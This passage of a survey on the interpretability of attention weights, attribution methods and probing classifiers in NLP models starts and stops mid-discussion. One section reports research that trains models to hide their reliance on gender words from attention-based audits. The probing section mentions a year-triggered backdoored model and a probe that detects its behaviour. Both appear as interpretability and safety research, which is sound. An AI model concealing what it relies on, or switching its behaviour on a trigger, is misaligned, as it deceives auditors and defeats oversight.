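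Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention varies without adversarial training. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot, so it is less impressive that adversarial training found different weights for those patients.

In a third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took a simple classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and made it combine the words using weights from other sources, including the recurrent model. If the recurrent model's weights were arbitrary, they should not help the classifier.

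For the last test, they trained a complete adversarial model instead of editing the attention weights separately for each text. The training objective rewarded matching the original model's predictions and keeping the attention weights far from the original's. They then used the adversary's attention weights to guide the simple classifier as well.

| F1 | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
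| Recurrent model, learned attention | 77.5 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 90.2 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 70.6 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| Simple classifier, equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Simple classifier, weights it learned itself | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Simple classifier, recurrent model's weights | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Simple classifier, adversary's weights | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

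The simple classifier did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights do pick out informative words. The classifier did poorly with the adversary's weights except on the anaemia task, where those weights had stayed closer to the original ones.

However, weights can be useful without being faithful. The adversary for IMDB reached an F1 of 90.5, as good as the original model, although its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. A model can therefore predict normally while its weights are a bad guide to the informative words. This supports Jain and Wallace, this time with weights that a model really produces. On diabetes, a similar divergence lowered F1 to 69.0. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but considerably harder than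 the text-by-text search had suggested. They thought attention could still serve as a plausible explanation, and advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful one.

### Removing the parts with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. The models assigned each text a topic or a star rating from five or ten labels.

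In one type of model, the last attention layer weights whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, as you would expect if attention tracks importance. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these texts typically had ten sentences or fewer. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

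They then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and did the same with the items ranked by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. If another ranking changes the decision after fewer removals, attention has not put the most important items first. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to rival explanations is weaker here, because this test compares two rankings of the same items by their effects on the decision.

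Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for simple encoders. Serrano and Smith did not test self-attention, the kind used in BERT, and warned that it might behave differently.

### Tasks that need attention

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues thought the dispute relied too much on classifying single texts. In that setting, the query is a fixed vector learned in training, so a word's score depends only on its own hidden vector. They argued that attention then works as a gate, scaling each word's contribution up or down, and that its weights do not show the model's reasoning. With a pair of texts, the weights on one text also depend on the other.

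They compared ordinary models with versions that used equal attention weights throughout training and testing, and with versions whose learned weights they shuffled at test time.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| SNLI, accuracy | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Questions on CNN news, accuracy | 63.4 | 32.6 | 8.6 |
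| English–German translation, BLEU | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

Much of this large contrast comes from the design of the SNLI model. Its classifier receives a weighted sum of words from the first sentence only, and the second sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights. A model with equal weights therefore has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other without access to the second. It scores 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels.

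Even when a model needs attention to do a task, its attention weights may not match other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace also tested SNLI and question answering, and attention weights agreed with gradients no better on those tasks than on film reviews.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, people usually said they were. They rarely said so after the weights were shuffled, yet the model still classified 84% of the sampled reviews correctly. On a synthetic question-answering task, shuffling reduced accuracy in the sample from 98% to 24%. In one review, "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the top words were "great", "too" and "bad". The model gave weight to both positive and negative words, as one would expect if attention acts as a gate that passes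 any emotional word to the classifier, which then determines the sentiment.

### Training a model to show misleading attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, examined what happens when the developer has something to hide. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

−λ log(1 − a)

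Here a is the total attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if half the attention falls on those words and 0.01λ if 1% does. It discourages attention to the words but does not stop the model from using them.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. A recurrent model put 50.3% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Ms." and reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 93.3% when these words were unavailable. When training penalised attention to gender words, that attention fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. In a separate study, people who saw such manipulated attention believed that the model did not rely on gender.

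The information can get through in several ways. A recurrent network can copy it into the vectors of neighbouring, permitted words. A model that cannot do this can enlarge the vectors of the forbidden words, since a weight of 0.01 on a vector 50 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on the original vector.

The trick worked less well in another task, where each input was a sentence from a film review followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the whole review sentence was forbidden. The penalty lowered the recurrent model's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%, which was still better than chance.

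Pruthi and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, penalising either the average or the largest weight that CLS gave to forbidden words across heads. Penalising the largest weight anticipates an auditor who checks each head separately. Across most of their models and tasks, attention to the forbidden words fell sharply with little loss of accuracy. Low attention therefore does not prove that a model ignores gender, unless the auditor also knows how the developer trained it. The result does not show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

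### From one attention layer to 144 heads

In the recurrent models, all the information reaches the classifier through one weighted sum. BERT's last layer adds the output of attention to a CLS vector that has already collected information in eleven earlier layers. A word with no weight in the last layer may therefore still have affected the prediction through an earlier layer. As in the recurrent models, the vector at each word's position also mixes in information from other words, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the word alone.

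It is also not obvious which weights to show. A common method, described in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026), scores each word by the attention it receives from CLS in the last layer. The same study multiplies these weights by their gradients, because the raw weights do not show whether attention affected the output. *Learning to Explain* (2026) warns that averaging the heads may discard information. It keeps the weights from CLS to each word and from that word to CLS in all 12 heads of the last layer, and trains a model to estimate the word's importance from these 24 numbers.

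The argument that attention is only a gate does not apply to BERT, because every token in BERT has its own query. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in a growing number of BERT's layers, accuracy fell substantially, even on single-text tasks. This is unsurprising, since tokens in BERT exchange information only through attention. The result shows that BERT depends on its attention patterns as a whole, but not that the word with the largest weight mattered most to a particular prediction.

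Direct comparisons on BERT are less favourable to raw attention weights. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tested explanations of BERT-Base's predictions by removing words in order of their supposed importance. Its own method, which uses hidden vectors, ranked words more faithfully than raw attention or rollout, which combines the weights from all layers.

### Moving attention in language models

If attention controls what information a model uses, changing the attention should change the model's output. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this on four text-generating models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context across a clause, so they added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in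 every head and layer.

Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% at the strongest setting. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement. The larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, though this result is based on only two runs. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour rather than controlling it.

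The experiment supports this conclusion less firmly than they suggest. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five places back, not at the longer distances where they also looked for effects. They report the outcome as a change in "degradation", which they define elsewhere as a decline in attention with distance. They don't define it separately for this experiment, so it is unclear which aspect of the models' behaviour failed to improve. Pushing all heads in the same direction could also hide the effect of a few that matter.

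They also compared how well models could retrieve a name from earlier in a text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors 84.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the smaller LLaMA model. Dangal and Shakya take this as evidence against the idea that declining attention limits retrieval. But in this comparison, the model that retrieved better, OPT-1.3B, was also the one whose attention declined less with distance.

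Two other studies of language models found a mismatch between attention and behaviour, though neither manipulated attention directly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a certain word. Average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several messages inserted into a model's input. The message that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only one that had an effect received less. Both studies averaged over heads, so they are stronger evidence against average attention as an explanation than against the weights of a particular head.

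### Attention maps that help a translation model

Attention did much better in Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They reasoned that a good explanation of one model's translations should help another model reproduce them. They used eight methods to score how much each source word contributed to each word of a translation by a trained "teacher" model. They then fed these scores into the attention layers of an initially untrained "student" model during both training and testing.

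For German to English, the student scored 25.8 BLEU without help. Given attention weights from Marian-MT, one of the two teachers, it scored 45.8. Value zeroing, which measures how a token's representation changes when another token's value vector is set to zero, did equally well. The best gradient-based method reached 37.7 and the worst 29.1.

The result depended on the teacher and on how the scores entered the student. With mBART, a larger teacher, attention maps for German to English made the student slightly worse under three of the four ways of combining them with its own attention. The fourth, multiplying the student's own scores by the maps, raised BLEU from 26.1 to 39.0, but value zeroing reached 51.4. Nourbakhsh and colleagues noticed that mBART put a lot of attention on the last source token, which resembles BERT's attention to SEP. The maps helped in the student's encoder, but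 they rarely helped and often did harm in the layers that connect the encoder to the decoder.

These scores also differ greatly from those of a normal translation test, because the researchers used the finished translation to compute the maps, which can therefore leak information about the answer. They describe this as an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank the methods. The ranking may favour attention, because the student receives every explanation through its own attention layers, and a separate experiment found that a transformer could reproduce attention maps more easily than the other maps. The researchers also averaged attention over all layers and heads, but took most of the gradient scores from only the first layer. The study shows that attention can contain useful information about which source words correspond to which translated words, but it does not test whether the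 teacher would have translated differently without a highly weighted word.

### What each side has established

For recurrent classifiers, the critics have shown that a large weight is weak evidence that a word caused the prediction. Even the results from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary support this. But the critics have not shown that the weights are meaningless, and a simple classifier did better with weights taken from another model, which is good evidence that they aren't. Attention was a far better guide in models whose hidden vectors each represented a single word, so its usefulness also depends heavily on the encoder.

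BERT is at the other extreme, with twelve layers that mix information between words, so a large weight on "hairy" in the last layer of the advertisement classifier would not show that the word lowered the predicted chance of a reply.

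## Measures of influence that correct or replace raw attention weights

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a large weight on a short vector can add less to the head's output than a small weight on a long one. Suppose a head gives "is" a weight of 0.8 and "hairy" a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. Their contributions then have lengths of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so "hairy" adds five times as much as "is".

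Some researchers correct attention weights for what they leave out, while others replace them with measures that connect each input word directly to the output.

### The length and direction of value vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the attention weight alone. Each value vector is first multiplied by the output matrix that recombines the heads, because that matrix can also stretch or shrink it. If α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector after this multiplication, the measure is ‖αf(x)‖, where the double bars stand for length.

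Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT-Base, using the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. For ordinary tokens, the weight and the length of f(x) were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For SEP the correlation was −0.69, so SEP tended to get the most weight where its vector was shortest. By the new measure, SEP, CLS and punctuation contributed little despite their large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues saw this pattern in most of BERT's heads, and it supports Clark and colleagues' idea that attention to SEP is a "no-op".

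BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words more through shorter vectors than through lower attention weights. When special tokens and punctuation were excluded, the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.69, compared with 0.28 between rarity and attention weight.

Length alone is still not enough, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the output. If v is the value vector after the output matrix and o is the output, a token's contribution weight is

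α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(angle between v and o)

These numbers sum to 1, but some can be negative. If the two vectors in the example above point the same way, the output has length 0.48, and "is" and "hairy" contribute 0.17 and 0.83. If they point in opposite directions, the output has length 0.32 and the contributions are −0.25 and 1.25.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a text-generating model, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14.2% of the contribution. For the other tokens, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution, while the weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83%.

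### Different weights, the same output

Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could leave a recurrent model's prediction almost unchanged. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different weights in a transformer can give exactly the same output if the text is long enough.

To see why, suppose three tokens have value vectors with only one number each, and those numbers are 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. Nobody could tell from the output which weights the head had used.

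When an input has more than 65 tokens, the attention weights in a BERT head can change without changing the head's output or anything computed from it, including the prediction. Each value vector has 64 numbers, so an alternative set of weights must reproduce the 64 numbers of the head's output and also sum to 1, which makes 65 conditions. With 128 tokens there are 128 weights, which leaves at least 63 independent ways to change them. The weights can't become negative, but the softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so there is always some room to change them, though very little when one token has nearly all the weight.

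Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In the three-token example, both sets of weights reduce to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). In BERT, this removed the peak of attention to SEP in the middle layers. Effective and raw attention were identical below 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer, so the distinction matters for a long hotel review but not for the six tokens of "my dog is hairy".

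Effective attention is hard to interpret because its values can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant whose values are non-negative and do sum to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights from queries and keys, and finds that the size of the key vectors also matters a great deal. The alternative weights may therefore be ones that the head could never compute. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to Jain and Wallace.

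### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, 2020) tried to trace the mixture of words at each position back to the input with a method called attention rollout. For each layer, they average the attention weights over all heads to get a matrix A, with one row for each token being updated. They then compute (A + I)/2, where the identity matrix I links each token only to itself and represents the residual connection, which adds a token's earlier vector to the output of attention. Multiplying the resulting matrices across layers gives each input token's share of each final vector.

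Here is the calculation for two layers and two tokens, CLS and "hairy", with invented weights.

| | CLS from CLS | CLS from "hairy" | "hairy" from CLS | "hairy" from "hairy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, (A + I)/2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2, A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, (A + I)/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

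"Hairy" can reach the final CLS vector by two routes. It can enter CLS in layer 1 and stay there, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. It can also stay in its own position in layer 1 and enter CLS in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Rollout adds the two and gets 0.36, compared with a raw weight of 0.2 in the last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder that read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the missing verb was singular or plural. They measured a word's importance by blanking it out and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, this importance had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the CLS token's raw attention weights and 0.71 with its rollout weights.

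The advantage nearly vanished on a more typical model, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT that was fine-tuned to judge sentences from film reviews. There, the correlation with gradient scores was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. It ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward network and the rescaling steps known as layer normalisation. It also treats all heads alike and assumes that the residual connection always supplies exactly half of the result. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of what happens to the hidden vectors.

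In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) include most of the missing parts. For each pair of tokens, they add up the weighted value vectors from all heads. When a token is paired with itself, they also add its input vector, so the residual connection has its actual weight instead of a fixed half. They then apply both of the layer's normalisations, take the length of the resulting vector, and multiply the results across layers, as in rollout. They leave out the feed-forward network, apart from its indirect effect on the second normalisation, because the network is nonlinear and its output can't be divided neatly among the input tokens.

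They compared several versions with gradient scores for BERT-Base, fine-tuned to judge film reviews (SST-2), decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detect hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows the average rank correlation for the final CLS vector.

| What is multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
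| Attention weights with residual fixed at half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Lengths of weighted value vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same, with the real residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from the value vectors and the real residual. Including more of the layer doesn't always help, since adding only the first normalisation undid all the gains. The comparison also treats gradient scores as the standard, which raises the question of why one shouldn't use them instead of GlobEnc. Modarressi and colleagues answer that gradient methods are slow, giving an example of two hours against five seconds for 256 texts. But the slow method in that example computes gradients between the hidden vectors of every pair of tokens in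 every layer, which takes far more computation than scoring only the input words.

### Removing words to test a ranking

A more direct test is to remove the words that an explanation picks out and see what happens to the prediction. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) made two versions of this test standard. If p is the probability that the model gives to its prediction,

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the chosen words)

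sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(chosen words alone)

Suppose the advertisement classifier predicts with a probability of 0.90 that a visitor won't write. Without "hairy" the probability is 0.60, and with "hairy" alone it is 0.85. The comprehensiveness of "hairy" is then 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the chosen words lowers the probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words barely lowers it.

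Both tests give the model texts unlike any it saw in training, so the probability may drop because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing. They also mislead when a text gives the same information twice. If the advertisement says that the dog is hairy and that it moults, the model may use both words but make the same prediction when either one is removed.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone used removal tests to compare contribution weights with raw attention in four text-generating models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, instead of deleting words, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. On a set of mathematical word problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate.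 Raw attention did worst, taking the length of the value vectors into account helped, and adding their direction helped most. The paper shows the margins as curves, without a summary figure.

This result depends on a choice that favours contribution weights. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected attention sinks, such as the first token, from removal. When they allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens that raw attention ranked highest made the models collapse at once. Under comprehensiveness, a collapse counts in favour of the ranking, but they interpret it as a sign that raw attention overstates the importance of sinks. Yet when they shrank the first token's value vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B in another experiment, the predictions got steadily worse, so the model does depend on the sink. Contribution weights are better at ranking the words that carry meaning, which is usually what people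 want from an explanation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not test encoders, although the formula would apply to them.

Tests on BERT itself also give evidence against using attention to measure a word's importance. In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) fine-tuned the model on four collections of reviews and tweets, then deleted words in the order of importance given by each explanation method. Accuracy fell at a similar rate for two gradient methods and for layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each layer, from the last back to the input. A method that traces relevance back through attention weights alone, ignoring residual connections, gave results close to those of deleting words at random.

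### Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the dispute over attention had overlooked an obvious alternative, which was to use existing methods designed to show which input words matter most to a prediction. Most of the researchers involved wanted a faithful answer to that question for the people who build models. The existing methods usually cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after information from different words has mixed. The usual practical argument for attention, that its weights are easy to obtain, is also weak, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

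A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributes to it. If the output is 5a + b, with a = 0 and b = 2, the output is more sensitive to a, but its entire value comes from b. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 for a and 2 for b. For text, the inputs are the numbers in each word's starting vector, and the method adds up the products for each word.

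Gradients fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose a score rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as if x did not matter. Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by starting from a neutral input, called the baseline, and averaging the gradients on the way to the real one:

attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the path

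With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the score. Attributions from this method always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. For text, the baseline might be a row of mask tokens or of zeros, and the choice can change the result.

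*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which scores each word using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP adds the words to an empty text one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each word's changes over all possible orders. Suppose the advertisement classifier gives the chance of a reply as 0.5 for an empty text, 0.5 for "not", 0.3 for "hairy" and 0.6 for "not hairy". If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and "hairy" then adds 0.1. If "hairy" comes first, it lowers the output by 0.2 and "not" then adds 0.3. The averages are 0.15 for "not" and −0.05 for "hairy", which sum to the rise of 0.1 from the empty text to "not hairy".

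Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that divide a prediction into a sum of contributions, only SHAP has a certain set of desirable properties. Calculating its values exactly requires considering every subset of the words in a text, and a text of 20 words has over a million, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample. Someone must also decide what the model receives in place of an absent word. Researchers have applied SHAP widely, including to predictions of hotel choices from reviews.

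Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found that part of this disagreement is systematic. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and no position or symbol should have stood out. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients were spread more evenly over positions but favoured full stops over commas. Both methods explained the same models, so the models can't be the only source of the bias.

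Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that these methods have limits. A list of scores, one per word, explains little about a network with many interacting parts, and they considered it hardly possible to understand a prediction fully from the input words alone. They also thought it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model.

### Models that differ only in their random start

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on the same data, using BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of each. The data were financial headlines, two sets of film reviews, and biographies. Each pair started from the same pretrained encoder and differed only in the random starting values of the new classification layers on top. The two models in a pair made the same prediction for 88% to 98% of the test texts.

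For each text on which a pair of models agreed, the researchers listed the top quarter of tokens according to each model. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across all models, data sets and attribution methods, the average ranged from 35% to 82%, which means the two lists shared between about half and nine tenths of their tokens. Random lists would score about 14%, so the explanations were far from arbitrary, but they could differ a lot on a single text. For one sentence about a suspense film, both models predicted a positive review, but only "at" and "yarn" were among the top six tokens for both. One model's list also included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the other's included "heart" and "suspense".

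They also compared each trained model with an untrained one, in which the classification layers still had random values.

| Attribution method | Overlap of two trained models | Overlap of a trained and an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

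Only SHAP shows a clear difference with an untrained model, although one would expect much less overlap for the other methods too. This is a little less surprising given that the untrained model kept the trained model's encoder. Gradients may mostly reflect the encoder, which would make them a poor guide to what the classifier learned from its labels.

On the untrained models, removing words in the order an attribution method gave usually changed the prediction sooner than removing them at random. This is better taken as a warning that a good score on a removal test is not evidence that the model has learned anything sensible. Zafar and colleagues count it as a failure of the methods, but an untrained classifier still computes its predictions from the text, and a faithful explanation should identify the words that drive them.

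Equally accurate models can have different explanations, because accuracy depends only on the predictions for the test texts, while attributions depend on how the output would change if the text were different. Suppose every advertisement contains either both "hairy" and "moults" or neither. One model subtracts 2 from its score for "hairy", another subtracts 2 for "moults", and a third subtracts 1 for each. All three make identical predictions for every real advertisement, but deleting "hairy" changes the score by 2 in the first model, by 0 in the second and by 1 in the third. These explanations differ, but each is faithful to its own model. The data do not favour any of the three models, so the random start can determine which one training finds. Zafar and colleagues suspect that this kind of redundancy causes some of the instability. Unstable attributions therefore do not prove the method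 unfaithful, unless one assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg questioned.

The size of the problem depends on the task. Wu and Ong found it milder, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between the relevance scores from two differently initialised BERT models. Agreement was generally lower on longer texts. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per task with different random seeds and compared only those that were equally accurate. When the label depended on whether a sentence contained "John" or "James", the explanations were almost identical. When one class was defined only by the absence of "John", the explanations for that class correlated with their average at only about 0.7, because there was no word to highlight. Explanations were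 also less stable when the models classified French articles as news or opinion than when they classified abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics, probably because the two sciences have such different vocabularies. Some of the gap may also be due to the articles being longer and in another language.

The type of model can also affect the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP attributions across 24 data sets of tables rather than text. SHAP ranked the features identically for models of the same type trained on the same data, but often differently for equally usable models of different types.

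An explanation taken from a single fine-tuned BERT may therefore describe one training run more than the task. Loncour and colleagues recommend examining the distribution of explanations across many equally accurate models. If "hairy" ranks high in nearly all of them, the dog's owner can at least be confident that the word's importance is not an accident of the random seed.

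## What a probing classifier measures

Attribution scores rank the words of a text by their effect on a prediction, but they do not show what information a model's hidden vectors contain. To find this out, researchers train a probing classifier, or probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from those vectors.

The researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled texts through it and stores the hidden vectors from one layer. If h is one of these vectors, the simplest probe computes

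softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row and b one number per label, so the probe outputs a probability for every label. Training adjusts only W and b. The probe's score is its accuracy on new texts. Researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer to see where the property is easiest to extract.

### A part-of-speech probe from data to accuracy

Suppose linguists have tagged every word in 10,000 sentences with one of 17 parts of speech. In "she walks the hairy dog", the tags are pronoun, verb, determiner, adjective and noun. A researcher sets 1,000 sentences aside for testing, runs all 10,000 through BERT-Base and keeps the vectors from one layer, for example layer 6. Each word needs a single vector, even if the tokenizer has split it into pieces. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) averages the vectors of the pieces, while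 *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the vector of the last piece.

The probe has 17 × 768 = 13,056 weights, plus the 17 numbers in b. For "walks", it computes a score for each of the 17 tags and predicts the tag with the highest score. Suppose it tags 96% of the test words correctly. How impressive that is depends on how accurate simpler methods are. The common-class baseline, which always predicts the most frequent tag, might be right for 20% of words.

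A probe on the starting vectors, before any layer has added context, is a much harder baseline to beat. It has to give "walks" the same tag in "she walks the dog" and "long walks tire the dog", so it gets at least one of them wrong, but most words nearly always have the same tag. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at this stage. Only the last 7 of the 96 points would then be evidence that BERT's layers add anything.

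Researchers can also train the same probe on a copy of BERT with random weights. Even a random network passes on some information about each word and its neighbours, which a probe can learn to use. Researchers can therefore credit pretraining only with the accuracy the probe gains on pretrained BERT over the random copy.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, some prefer linear probes like the one above because they are less likely to memorise their training examples, while others object that linear probes miss properties encoded nonlinearly. The study compromised with a single hidden layer of 50 units. The choice of probe can change the result. In *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues inserted extra trainable layers between a frozen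 encoder and its probe, and scores on linguistic tasks consistently rose. They describe this as an improvement in the representations, but the encoder's own vectors had not changed, so it could equally be that a stronger probe extracted more from them.

### What a positive or negative result shows

If the part-of-speech probe clearly beats its baselines, we can conclude that parts of speech are decodable from the vectors in layer 6, meaning that a classifier of this kind can predict them, at least for texts like the test sentences. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* calls this the answer to a "proxy question", because researchers really want to know whether the model has learned the property.

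A probe may decode a property that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the output changes. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. Or it may have memorised its training examples, which researchers check for using control tasks with random labels.

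A probe can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model relies on the information it decodes. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that behaved normally when the year in the prompt was 2023 but dangerously when it was 2024. Researchers built a detector from the difference between the model's hidden vectors for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector ranked a prompt that triggered the dangerous behaviour above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

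A failed probe is weaker evidence still, because the vectors may encode the property in a form the probe cannot extract. Suppose two entries of a hidden vector are each 0 or 1, and the label depends on whether they are equal. The vector determines the label, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer can classify all four. A probe may also fail because it had too few training examples. A negative result shows only that this type of probe, with this training data, could not predict the property from this layer.

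### The structural probe

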